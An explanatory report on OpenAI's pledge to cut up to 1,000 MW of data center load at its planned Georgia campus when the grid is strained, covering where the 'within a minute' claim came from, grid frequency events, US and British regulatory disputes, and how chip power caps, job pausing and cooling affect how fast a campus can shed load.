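# How OpenAI's AI compute campuses are meant to shed load within about a minute

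## What has OpenAI promised, and where does the one-minute figure come from?

OpenAI trains and runs its AI models in data centers, buildings full of computer chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. A compute campus is a large group of these buildings on one site, and the biggest ones now planned would use as much electricity as a large city. A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. The strain is greatest during the few hours a year when a heat wave or cold snap drives up the use of air conditioning or heating. A utility that takes on such a large customer must either build enough power plants and lines to meet demand in those hours or get the customer to use less electricity during them.

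On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced the Grid Protectors Program, under which its future US campuses would use less power when the grid is under strain. The first is a planned campus in Effingham County, near Savannah, Georgia, where OpenAI has agreed to cut demand by up to 1,000 megawatts out of about 3,200. Some press reports say the cut would happen within a minute. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how quickly it would happen, and the one-minute figure most likely comes from a London trial unrelated to the Georgia campus.

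### Power, energy and the vocabulary of a cut

The *load* of a site is the electric power it draws at a given moment, in megawatts (MW). A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy a one-megawatt load uses in an hour. A cut of 1,000 MW that lasts one minute saves about 17 MWh, and the same cut held for four hours saves 4,000 MWh. A grid operator facing a sudden shortage cares mostly about how many megawatts are cut and how soon, while the customer giving up its computing cares a good deal about how long the cut lasts.

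*Shedding load*, or *curtailment*, means reducing the power a site draws from the grid, on request or by order. Under a *demand response* arrangement, a customer sheds load when the utility or grid operator asks. *Firm load* is load the grid must serve at all times, and *flexible load* is load it may ask the customer to reduce. Planners tend to treat a big industrial site as entirely firm load. In Britain, the law requires them to assume that such a site will draw its full peak even on the worst winter evening, according to *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius. A 3,200 MW campus with 1,000 MW of flexible load would need only 2,200 MW of firm supply.

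An imaginary event shows how the other grid terms fit together. On a hot afternoon the campus draws 3,200 MW, and the utility sends a *dispatch signal*, the instruction to cut: 1,000 MW, starting ten minutes from now, fully down one minute after that, for three hours. Those ten minutes are the *notice period*. The slide from 3,200 to 2,200 MW is the *ramp*, and its speed here is 1,000 MW per minute, or about 17 MW every second. (The climb back up at the end is a ramp too.)

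"Within a minute" can therefore mean that the load falls over the course of a minute, after whatever notice the contract allows, or that the whole cut is in place a minute after the signal arrives, with no time to prepare.

*Training* means building or adjusting an AI model, and *inference* means running a finished model to answer requests. A training run can stop and later resume from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its state. An operator can also slow the work without stopping it by setting a *power cap*, a software limit on how much power a chip may draw.

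After asking the campus to cut its load, the utility can check whether it complied by comparing the actual load with a *baseline*, an estimate of what the campus would have drawn without the request. The contract can instead set a *firm service level*, a load that the campus must not exceed during the event. This method needs no estimate. If the campus was drawing 2,400 MW when the request came, a firm service level of 2,200 MW would require a cut of only 200 MW. With either method, the utility can monitor the load through *telemetry*, power readings that the site sends continuously.

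### The pledge of November 2, 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* is more a statement of intent than a set of terms. The company promises to work out "arrangements for our future campuses" with utilities, regulators and policymakers, so that the sites draw less power whenever the grid is short of it. Its examples are cold snaps in the north and heat waves in the south.

The word "future" excludes campuses already operating, such as the one in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) describes Abilene as the company's first campus operating at scale. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026), an Axios article, describes the pledge more narrowly still, as applying to US campuses that OpenAI "directly develops". By that wording, the pledge would not cover the Ports campus, on a federal site under redevelopment.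 The developer SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center there and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, with the first 800 MW expected in 2028. The wording does not prevent OpenAI and SB Energy from agreeing on something similar for that site.

For the campuses the promise covers, most of the engineering details are not yet settled. OpenAI plans to agree with each utility on "how much demand can be reduced, how quickly and for how long". Geman reports that the terms will differ by campus and that OpenAI will announce them as it settles them.

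OpenAI acknowledges that flexibility cannot replace investment in new energy supply and transmission, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026), a summary of the announcement. By the Georgia figures, a campus that gives up 1,000 MW still needs about 2,200 MW in the worst hour of the year and the full 3,200 MW in ordinary hours. OpenAI's case for the program rests on cost. A customer that buys a lot of power steadily spreads the grid's fixed costs over more sales, and if it also cuts its use at busy times, it adds less to the peak that the grid has to be built for.

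OpenAI equates 1,000 MW with the average demand of roughly 700,000 households. That is about 1.4 kilowatts each, or a little over 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, which is reasonable for Georgia. Households draw more than this average in a heat wave, so 1,000 MW would cover fewer of them in the hours when a cut would matter most.

OpenAI had been making such promises for about a year. In a December 2025 filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission, OpenAI named a "Grid Flexibility Initiative" that would "lead the way where possible". In January 2026 it announced the Stargate Community plan, named after its $500 billion data center building program. Each site was to have its own plan, with OpenAI funding new power and storage where needed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI promises to keep Stargate data center costs down*. The sites would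 also act as flexible loads, cutting their power use when the grid was under stress, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Vows Stargate Campuses Won't Raise Local Power Bills*. The main change between January and November was that OpenAI now had a signed contract.

The data center industry used to resist shedding load. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman about a meeting roughly a year earlier in which another very large data center company was still defending "the five nines", or 99.999 percent availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. "I don't think anybody's doing that now," he added. Plautz (2025), in *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid*, wrote that the industry had for years calculated its power needs around five nines, and that even the lowest-grade data centers wanted power more than 99 percent of the time.

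McCarrick's remark is one executive's impression, and his company benefits if regulators believe it. Still, in August 2025 Plautz could say only that the old attitude "might be changing". It also helps that a campus cut to 2,200 MW is still running. Whether users notice depends on which work the operator stops.

Lawmakers may turn such promises into obligations before OpenAI has finished negotiating them. Geman notes that a Senate permitting bill would explicitly let states require data centers to limit their power use at times as a condition of grid service. FERC has also ordered grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large power users, and some provisions of the order favor flexible users.

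### The Georgia contract

The campus in Effingham County, which OpenAI calls Project Camellia, is the only site where a contract backs the pledge. Kann (2026), in *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*, reports that the campus is on course to become the largest single user of electricity in Georgia. Its needs roughly equal the output of three reactors at Plant Vogtle, the nuclear station outside Augusta.

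OpenAI announced the project on July 22, 2026, and its power is due to arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. The same day, Georgia Power (2026), the utility that will supply it, published an outline of the deal. Under the 25-year agreement, OpenAI pays the full cost of the infrastructure and electric service and provides up to 1,000 MW of "flexible demand response". Georgia Power can reduce the energy it delivers to the site "during certain times" to support grid stability. The utility ranks this among the largest demand response commitments by any single facility in the country.

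The outline lacks details that matter to a grid operator. It caps the reduction at "up to 1,000 MW" but states no minimum. "Certain times" could mean a handful of hours a year or a few hundred. Since the power arrives in phases, the campus may not have 1,000 MW to give up in its first year or two. Georgia Power also describes the cut in two ways, saying that OpenAI "will reduce its power use" and then that the utility itself can reduce what it delivers. The first is ordinary demand response, in which the utility asks and the customer turns its machines down. The second might be only a contractual right to give that instruction, or it might be a physical means of limiting the supply, which would be very different for the people running the computers.

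Georgia Power also expects the arrangement to let it invest in fewer new power plants. This is consistent with OpenAI's own caveat, since some new plants would still be built, but it makes a missed cut more serious. If a utility has left plants out of its plans because it was counting on the 1,000 MW, a missed cut on the afternoon of highest demand would cause a shortage that those plants would have prevented.

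OpenAI does not yet have a campus in Georgia where it could test its system. The headline on Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* was therefore wrong to describe the company as "testing" the system there. In July OpenAI said it was still at the beginning of the development process, with significant work left on design, financing and the operating model. The first power is not due until 2028. A concept plan of the site came out in late August as part of a regional impact report, according to Statesboro Herald's *Georgia Power, OpenAI contract approved for Effingham center* (2026).

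When the campus cuts its demand from 3,200 to 2,200 MW, power still flows into it, and the plants that had been supplying the other 1,000 MW supply other customers instead. The website Live in the Future mistakenly described this part of the deal as a "reverse-flow provision" under which OpenAI would provide up to 1,000 MW back to the grid. To send power out, the campus would need generators or batteries producing more than its entire load at that moment. The mistake probably arose because, for an operator balancing supply and demand, the cut has the same effect as a 1,000 MW power plant starting up. The industry's habit of saying that a customer "provides" demand response adds to the confusion.

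### How the contract got through review

The Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC), which regulates the state's electric utilities, tightened its rules for very large customers in 2025. Georgia Power must now give the commission every new contract with a data center above 100 MW at least 30 days before signing, according to The Current GA's *The Tide* (2026). The commission's staff can object to terms that fail to protect existing customers from the costs of adding a new one. Six contracts went through this review before OpenAI's, and the staff filed no objections.

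Georgia Power filed the OpenAI contract on July 15, a week before the public heard of the project. The PSC staff had 30 days, until August 14, to object. On August 13 Tom Bond, the PSC's director of utilities, told the commissioners that "unless the company agrees to certain changes, staff would file an objection". Georgia Power filed for an extension the same day, and the deadline moved to August 26. Later papers in the case give the filing date as July 27, which is 30 days before the new deadline, so the extension seems to have been made by changing the filing date.

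On August 26 the staff and the utility signed a joint statement (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2026). The staff said it did not object, which was enough under the rules. The commissioners never voted directly on the contract, as Sierra Club's *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract* (2026) stressed. Commissioner Alicia Johnson, whose district includes Effingham County and who had pressed for closer scrutiny, supported the outcome.

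Georgia Power won the staff's support with concessions on money and disclosure. Most importantly, if a data center leaves early and causes a shortfall, the utility will not seek to recover it from customers below 100 MW. The shortfall is the gap between the forecast cost of serving all its large data center customers and what they pay over their initial contract terms. Termination fees and anything the utility earns by reselling the freed capacity reduce that gap first. The commission then decides who, if anyone, pays the rest, and it may assign some of it to other large customers.

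Georgia Power also agreed to report publicly twice a year on its large data center customers and to publish a summary of each new contract when it files the contract. OpenAI's contract stays secret, but its summary was due within ten days.

The concession that made the news was about household bills. Georgia Power had already promised that revenue from large customers would put "downward pressure" of at least $8.50 a month on a typical residential bill in 2029, 2030 and 2031. It raised that figure to $15 by committing to a minimum forecast of the revenue. The Current GA (2026) points out that bills could still rise, because storm damage or fuel costs can outweigh this pressure. The money comes from Georgia Power's large customers as a group, so the figure does not measure the value of OpenAI's flexibility.

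None of the concessions involves the 1,000 MW. The joint statement does not specify how fast, how often or for how long OpenAI must cut load. If the staff wanted changes to that part of the contract, the public settlement does not include them.

### Where the minute comes from

The Russian technology site 3DNews reported in a headline that OpenAI's data centers would cut their power "in a minute". The figure could be a contract term, a target OpenAI set for itself, or a journalist's paraphrase.

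The one-minute figure is unlikely to have come from the contract. Georgia Power's *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026) designates the entire contract a trade secret, and the utility's public outline from July gives no response time. The sealed text may well contain one, since a demand response contract would normally specify how quickly the customer must respond. But a reporter writing in November would have had no ordinary way of seeing it.

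The evidence that one minute is a company target is also weak. OpenAI's November post lists "how quickly" among the things it still has to agree with each utility, which suggests that it has not set a one-minute standard. Neither Geman's article nor Newsroom America's summary of the post gives a one-minute figure. The closest statement in OpenAI's July announcement is a promise that the campus will reduce its consumption "before residential customers are impacted", which sets the order of the cuts but not a time limit.

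That leaves the press, where a writer may have taken the figure from a British trial and attached it to OpenAI's announcement. Tom's Hardware covered the trial, which was backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, in a separate article. During the trial, a data center cut its power to around 66 percent in less than a minute. OpenAI was not among the organizations that ran it. The two would be easy to confuse in a short news item because the trial's cut of about a third is close to the 31 percent in the Georgia deal (1,000 MW out of 3,200).

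The evidence suggests that the one-minute figure is a press paraphrase, so it doesn't support quoting the figure as an OpenAI promise. This explanation is still a guess, because no published account confirms it. The headline also doesn't specify when the minute starts. "In a minute" could describe a campus that gets an hour's notice and then ramps down in 60 seconds, or one that cuts its power within 60 seconds of a signal it had no warning of.

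## When would a grid operator call for a cut, and how fast must it come?

A grid operator may have only seconds to deal with a power shortage when a large plant fails without warning, or a day when the forecast shows a heat wave or cold snap. OpenAI's pledge mainly concerns weather-related shortages, for which a one-minute cut is far faster than the operator needs. After a plant failure, a one-minute cut comes too late to stop the first fall in frequency but can still help afterward.

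### The first seconds after a plant fails

The large spinning generators on a grid turn in step, and their shared speed sets the grid's *frequency*, which is 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in Britain and 60 Hz in the United States. When a plant fails, the others must suddenly supply its customers too. The extra load slows them, and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, more equipment disconnects to avoid damage, and the whole grid can shut down.

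How quickly the frequency falls depends on how much power is missing and on *inertia*, the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines. *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident* (MacIver, Bell and Nedd, 2021) gives the rate of fall as the missing power times the normal frequency, divided by twice the stored energy. If a British grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1,000 MW, the rate is 1,000 × 50 ÷ 400,000, or 0.125 Hz per second. Britain starts disconnecting customers automatically at 48.8 Hz. If nothing slowed the fall, the frequency would drop from 50 Hz to that level in just under ten seconds.

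No control room can react that quickly, so grid operators pay for *frequency response* from batteries, power plants and some large customers, whose equipment measures the grid's frequency and responds automatically. In 2019 Britain's fastest service, provided mostly by batteries, had to start within half a second. Another had to deliver in full within ten seconds. The slowest had to respond within 30 seconds and sustain that response for half an hour, so a campus that took a full minute to cut its load would have been too slow for any of these services.

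### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

Emerald AI and its partners later re-enacted one such failure on a London computing cluster. In the original event, two power plants lost 981 MW in the first second and another 397 MW about a minute or more later, according to the *Interim Report into the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection (LFDD)* (2019) by National Grid ESO, the company that then ran the British grid. Losses from small local generators made up the rest of the initial shortage. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius incorrectly say that the two plants lost the full 1.38 GW (1,380 MW) "within seconds".

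The timings below come from that report, and most of the final megawatt figures come from the energy regulator Ofgem's investigation, *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

| Time after the fault | What happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Lightning strikes a transmission line | 50.0 Hz |
| About 1 second | Hornsea wind farm has lost 737 MW, Little Barford gas plant 244 MW and small generators about 500 MW | Falling |
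| 25 seconds | Automatic response stops the fall | 49.1 Hz |
| 45 seconds | The recovery stalls | 49.2 Hz |
| 58 seconds | A gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down (210 MW); more small generators follow (about 200 MW) | Falling again |
| 76 seconds | Automatic switches cut off 892 MW of customers | 48.8 Hz |
| 84 seconds | Staff shut down Little Barford's second gas turbine (187 MW) | Recovering |
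| Under 5 minutes | The control room has called up another 1,240 MW | 50.0 Hz |

About 1.15 million customers lost power, and the network companies reconnected all of them within 45 minutes.

Suppose the British grid had also been serving a computing campus with 1,000 MW to give up, and it had started cutting load automatically when the frequency fell below 49.7 Hz, about two seconds after the fault. On a steady one-minute ramp, the campus would have shed nearly 400 MW by the 25-second mark and the full 1,000 MW about 14 seconds before the switches disconnected customers. That would very probably have prevented the disconnection, because the grid was short by only a few hundred megawatts. Ofgem reports that cutting off 892 MW of customers relieved the transmission grid by only about 350 MW, since roughly 550 MW of small generators went offline at the same time. The frequency still began to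 recover almost at once.

A campus that waited for an instruction would have had less margin. If the control room had sent a signal 30 seconds after the fault, the same ramp would have cut about 770 MW by the time the switches acted. If it had sent the signal only when the first gas turbine failed, the ramp would have cut about 300 MW. Both figures assume that the load falls at a steady rate. In the second case, a campus that spent 50 seconds preparing and then dropped all its load at once would have cut nothing before the switches acted, even though it too would have cut its power within a minute of the signal.

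National Grid ESO also received only 1,090 MW of the 1,338 MW of frequency response it had under contract, by its interim count. MacIver and colleagues simulated the event and found that fuller delivery would have avoided the disconnection. A slower resource that delivers reliably can therefore be more useful than a faster one that delivers four-fifths of its contracted amount.

Georgia is less exposed than Britain to sudden changes in frequency, so Georgia Power has less need for a campus that can cut its load to correct them. Georgia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a single synchronized grid that covers most of the eastern half of the US and Canada and has far more inertia than Britain's. When about 1,500 MW of load suddenly disappeared from that grid in July 2024, the frequency rose by only 0.047 Hz, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load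 Reductions* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards. Britain's frequency fell by 0.9 Hz when it lost a similar amount of generation.

### Ten minutes, or a whole afternoon

Frequency response lasts only a short time, so the operator has to replace it quickly, in case something else fails, with plants or customers that can sustain their response for longer. US operators commonly hold reserves that can deliver in full within about ten minutes. A campus that can cut its load in one minute could spend several minutes saving its work first and still respond within that time.

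Extreme weather gives much more warning. On May 18, 2026, PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, said it had issued alerts for the next day, according to TMIA's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads*. On July 2, PJM's load reached a record 168,158 MW. The trade group Advanced Energy United reports PJM's estimate that 5,000 to 6,000 MW of demand response helped it meet that peak. One campus cutting its load by 1,000 MW would have added about a fifth to that demand response.

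Georgia Power presents OpenAI's commitment as help for the times "when demand is highest", so demand peaks are probably its main use. If the utility knows in the morning that it will be short of power from 4 p.m. to 9 p.m., it hardly matters whether the campus takes one minute or thirty to reduce its load, as long as it can keep it down for five hours.

Speed still has some value on such a day, because it lets the operator wait. When customers need two hours' notice, the operator has to call them based on a forecast, and some of those calls will prove unnecessary. A campus that could shed 1,000 MW within a minute of a signal could keep computing through the afternoon, on standby in case a plant failed, and might face fewer and shorter cuts. This may be the best reason for a utility and an AI company to want a one-minute cut, even though neither the weather nor the usual ten-minute reserve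 requires one.

### The five quantities that define a call

A contract for flexible load has to set the notice period, the size of the cut, the ramp, the duration and the number of events a year. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius use nearly the same list to define a flexible load, and argue that planners can treat such a load like infrastructure only if its behavior is "repeatable, enforceable, and verifiable". In the Georgia contract, only the maximum size of the cut is public.

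Existing demand response programs give much more notice than a minute. PJM's customers generally commit to cut within 30, 60 or 120 minutes of a call. Georgia Power has long offered large customers interruptible rates, under which they pay less for accepting cuts, typically on about half an hour's notice. It also offers rates under which it quotes prices a day or an hour ahead and customers decide how much to use. Half an hour suits a factory whose staff have to stop a production line by hand. A campus under software control could respond faster, but the usual terms would not require it to.

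The length, number and depth of cuts vary just as widely. Providers of Britain's slowest frequency response service had to sustain their response for 30 minutes, while a heat wave can require cuts of several hours on several days in a row. Some arrangements set no limit on the number of events. A British customer with a "non-firm" connection can often join the grid sooner, but in return the operator may cut its load by up to 100 percent during faults, outages or heavy loading, typically without payment.

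These quantities also trade off. A customer may accept cuts without notice if they are short and rare, and long cuts if it has a day to rearrange its work. A promise to cut "1,000 MW within a minute" specifies only two of the five quantities, or perhaps three, depending on when the minute starts, and the utility would need the rest to plan around it.

### Why a sudden drop is dangerous

Grid operators have always planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but they had much less reason to plan for suddenly losing a large customer until data centers began to cluster in places like northern Virginia.

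At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line there. Automatic equipment kept trying to put the line back in service, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lowered the voltage nearby for less than a tenth of a second. NERC found that many data centers count such dips and, after about three in a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, all from data centers that their own equipment had disconnected.

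When load disappears, generators produce more power than the grid is using, so they speed up and the frequency rises. The voltage rises too, because the lines are carrying less power. High voltage can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect. In 2024 the voltage reached 7 percent above its nominal level, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which support the voltage when lines are heavily loaded.

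The next big event came on July 22, 2026, the day OpenAI announced its Georgia campus. A line failed in northern Virginia, and data centers with a combined load of 2,970 MW disconnected. The voltage then jumped, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the overall drop at about 3,800 MW, its largest ever of this kind. Its operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the standards allow 30. The Effingham campus would draw 3,200 MW at full load, so if its protection equipment behaved the same way, a single fault could cause a drop nearly as large.

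A planned cut of 1,000 MW is much safer than this, because the operator knows its size and timing and the load comes down gradually. If no plant has failed and the campus is making room for the evening peak, the operator would probably prefer a slower ramp of ten or twenty minutes, because other plants have to reduce their output as quickly as the campus sheds load. A good contract would let the operator choose the ramp each time, with one minute as the fastest setting.

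NERC's existing standards do not cover computing loads. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for these loads by December 31. PJM does not expect the most relevant requirement, that data centers stay connected through brief disturbances, until 2027.

Restoring the load needs as much care as cutting it. Switching 1,000 MW back on instantly would affect the grid much like the failure of a 1,000 MW power plant. NERC considers how fast large loads reconnect just as critical as the ramp rates of power plants, and advises grid operators to specify it in their agreements with these customers. In Britain in 2019, the control room waited about nine minutes after the frequency had returned to 50 Hz before it let the network companies start reconnecting people. Two companies in the southeast started early, and Ofgem concluded that this could have put the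 recovery at risk.

### Who can order a data center to cut first?

Most demand response is voluntary, and customers get something in return for signing up. US regulators are now arguing over whether a grid operator may also make large data centers cut their power use before everyone else, even if they haven't signed up.

PJM tried to establish such a rule in 2026. Its last two capacity auctions, which buy commitments from power plants for future years, had failed to secure enough supply. *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* (Data Center Frontier, 2026) puts the latest shortfall at 6,831 MW. *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (Conboy, 2026) sets out the board's decision of July 27. From June 2027, new large loads that had not brought enough new supply would have to cut their power use before PJM called on its ordinary demand response customers. The threshold was 50 MW.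 PJM would tell each utility how many megawatts to shed, and the utilities and states would choose the customers.

Under PJM's plan, a company could avoid being cut first by paying for new power plants. OpenAI had already made a similar promise by signing the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, whose members undertake to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need (PJM, 2026). A campus that kept this promise with new capacity could have qualified for the exemption.

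Under PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), PJM would warn utilities to prepare when reserves were tightening and later instruct them to cut load. The proposal does not specify how much time would separate the two steps.

FERC rejected most of the plan in October, so the July decision is not in force. FERC found that the rule intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate against some customers (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). It left the matter largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026).

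Grid operators have a narrower option in emergencies. In January 2026 the US Department of Energy issued emergency orders on the use of backup generators at data centers and other large sites. The orders went to PJM, Duke Energy's two utilities in the Carolinas, and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. PJM obtained another in May. These orders are temporary, and a data center that switches to its own generators under them may keep computing. In PJM's emergency procedures, this step comes at the highest of three alert levels, when PJM is close to cutting off ordinary customers.

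FERC has not used its proceedings on large loads to set a national notice period for cuts; they deal mainly with the terms of connection. When FERC issued its order on connecting large loads on June 18, 2026, Commissioner David LaCerte said that it would dictate the solutions if the regional grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). PJM responded by proposing to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible load, customers that bring their own supply, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

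Texas has gone further by statute. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment or procedures that let their utility cut them off when ERCOT orders emergency power cuts. The law doesn't specify how many minutes' notice must come before these cuts. It also requires regulators to create a separate, voluntary service that pays large customers to reduce demand before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. The law is in force, but much of its effect depends on the rules the state's utility commission writes to implement it.

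The Senate permitting bill would explicitly let states set conditions of this kind and would leave the notice period to each state. It was still pending when Geman described it in early November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January.

Georgia Power does not belong to a regional market, so neither PJM's plan nor FERC's orders to the regional operators would have applied to the Effingham campus. The utility's right to call for the 1,000 MW cut, and any notice OpenAI gets, depend on the contract, except in an emergency that forces the utility to cut off customers of every kind.

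## How can a campus cut its computing power within a minute?

An AI chip can cut its power about a tenth of a second after a command arrives, a small fraction of the one minute allowed. On a campus the size of OpenAI's in Georgia, it would be harder to get the right commands to perhaps two million chips and bring their combined load down steadily while the cooling equipment lags behind. Nobody has tried this at anything near that scale.

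### From the signal to the meter

Two existing control systems show how the chain works. Emerald AI, which makes software for flexible data centers, used its Conductor platform in the London trial described in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo et al., 2026). GridPilot is an open-source controller from EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Constantinescu and Atienza timed its response on three NVIDIA V100 chips, an older model, in *GridPilot* (2026). Conductor is designed to protect urgent jobs while it cuts power, whereas GridPilot is designed to prioritize speed.

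The process starts when the campus receives the utility's dispatch signal. In London, staff at National Grid and the research institute EPRI entered the signal through an online portal. A utility calling on 1,000 MW would probably want a more reliable link. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) reports that Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, already requires a data link with large customers for telemetry, typically over optical fiber. A similar link could carry the dispatch signal, though neither OpenAI nor Georgia Power has said how the signal will travel.

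The software then decides which jobs to slow or stop. Conductor ranks jobs by how much delay their users will accept and predicts how much power each change would save. In London it learned the jobs' power patterns as they ran. For an earlier trial in Phoenix, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues measured every job in advance (*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, 2025). GridPilot looks up each chip's new power target in a table prepared beforehand, so it doesn't have to calculate the targets during an emergency. A campus that had to respond within a minute would probably also keep a plan ready and update it often as jobs start and finish.

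Next, the commands go out to the servers. In Phoenix, Conductor wrote each new power cap to a shared data store. A small program on every server monitored the store and applied the cap with NVIDIA's standard management tool. The Phoenix cluster had 256 chips. The London cluster had 96 and drew 130 kW, or about 1.35 kW per chip, including each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server. At the same rate, a campus with 2,700 MW of computing load would have about two million chips, in roughly 60,000 racks the size of those in London.

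The cooling responds more slowly than the chips. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and after the chips cut their power, the pumps, fans and chillers must keep removing the heat already in the building. In Constantinescu and Atienza's model, pump power falls with the square of the computing load and fan power with the cube, but only down to a minimum that keeps water and air moving. They estimate that a controller ignoring cooling can fall 4 to 7 percentage points short of its commitment at the site meter. They didn't measure how long a real cooling plant takes to reduce its power after the chips do.

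The utility measures the cut at the site meter, which records the power used for cooling and lost in electrical equipment as well as the power used for computing. In Texas, ERCOT requires readings from large loads at least every ten seconds. At that interval, an operator would get about six readings during a one-minute ramp.

| Step | Documented time | No published time for |
|---|---|---|
| The signal arrives | About 1 millisecond to read a network message (GridPilot) | A utility's link to a campus |
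| Software chooses the cuts | Under 0.05 milliseconds to look up a stored target (GridPilot) | Choosing among a campus's live jobs |
| Commands reach the chips | About 5 milliseconds (GridPilot) | Delivery across many buildings |
| Chip power falls | About 90 milliseconds (GridPilot) | A campus full of newer chips |
| Cooling power falls | None | The whole step |
| The meter confirms the cut | At most 10 seconds between readings (ERCOT's rule) | The Georgia campus's own meter |

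GridPilot took a median of 97 milliseconds to bring the chips' power to its new level, and its slowest response in 90 attempts took 101 milliseconds. When Constantinescu and Atienza sent the commands through ordinary Python software, the slowest 1 percent of responses took more than 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter for the fastest frequency response services, but not for a one-minute cut.

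The London cluster took about 40 seconds to cut its power by 30 percent, even though the signal was for an immediate response. Williams and colleagues don't say how those 40 seconds were spent. The chips can react much faster, so most of the time probably went into working out the cuts and pausing jobs. If so, a campus could save time by planning the cuts in advance.

### Caps, pauses and switching off

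A power cap is the quickest way to cut a chip's load. To stay under the cap, the chip lowers its voltage and its *clock speed*, the rate at which its circuits step through their work. Constantinescu and Atienza fitted this formula to their chips:

P = P_idle + αf + βf²L + γL

Here P is the chip's power, P_idle is its power when idle, f is the clock speed, and L is how heavily the job loads the chip. The other three symbols are constants fitted separately for each kind of job. Because one term contains the square of the clock speed, a modest slowdown can save a good deal of power. The test chips did the most work per unit of energy when capped at 150 watts, half their 300-watt maximum.

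An operator can also set the clock speed directly, but the chip's power still varies with the job. A power cap limits the chip's power and lets its speed vary, so it suits a contract written in megawatts.

Capping chip power can only partly reduce a server's power use. GridPilot's lowest setting was 100 watts, two-thirds below the chip's maximum. In Phoenix, where the chips had a 400-watt maximum, jobs slowed only a little under mild caps but much more under tight ones. The rest of the server also keeps drawing power. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that chips account for more than half of the power planned for one of NVIDIA's GB200 servers. If their share is between 50 and 70 percent and nothing else in the server changes, halving chip power cuts the server's total by only 25 to 35 percent.

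Pausing a job cuts power more but can take longer, because a training job normally saves a checkpoint before it stops. Colangelo and colleagues call the computing time lost to these checkpoints negligible for runs that last days or weeks, but that doesn't show that a very large job could finish saving within 60 seconds. A controller could cap the chips' power immediately and let the job save its work at the lower power. It could also freeze the job with its data still in the chips' memory, at the risk of losing recent work if the power failed.

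A paused chip still draws power because its transistors leak current, its memory needs power to hold data, and some circuits stay on to receive new work. Constantinescu and Atienza's V100s each drew 39 watts when idle, or 13 percent of their maximum. The server's processors, network equipment and fans also draw power. In Phoenix, Conductor could also move a job onto fewer chips so that it kept running, but this too required a checkpoint.

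Switching a server off removes nearly all of this remaining load. It is the slowest option because the server has to shut down in an orderly way and later restart, test its hardware and rejoin the network. The London and Phoenix trials relied on slowing and pausing work instead, and their results include no shutdown times. For a cut lasting an afternoon, an operator could pause jobs in the first minute and switch off the idle servers later.

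### Why large training runs make power swing

A training campus's load can rise and fall sharply even when nobody has asked the campus to change it. In each round of a large training run, thousands of chips process different pieces of data to calculate how the model should change, then combine their results before the next round can begin. Choukse and colleagues, who include staff from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, found that a chip can draw close to its maximum power while calculating and close to its idle power while exchanging results. Saving a checkpoint causes a similar dip.

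An ordinary data center runs thousands of unrelated tasks at once, so their changes in power draw mostly cancel out. In a training run, the chips' power draw rises and falls together, so the changes add up. Choukse and colleagues report that the combined draw can swing by tens of megawatts within a single data center. In the training run they measured, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or one cycle every third of a second to five seconds. Inference doesn't produce similar patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

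The frequency of the power swings can be more dangerous than their size. Generators and long transmission lines tend to oscillate at certain natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of them can make the oscillation grow. Below about 1 Hz, whole regions of the grid can oscillate against each other. At about 7 Hz and above, the vibration can twist and damage turbine shafts. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations with a driving force of about 200 MW, and they stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. Choukse and colleagues warn that the synchronized part of a large training load could be much larger than 200 MW.

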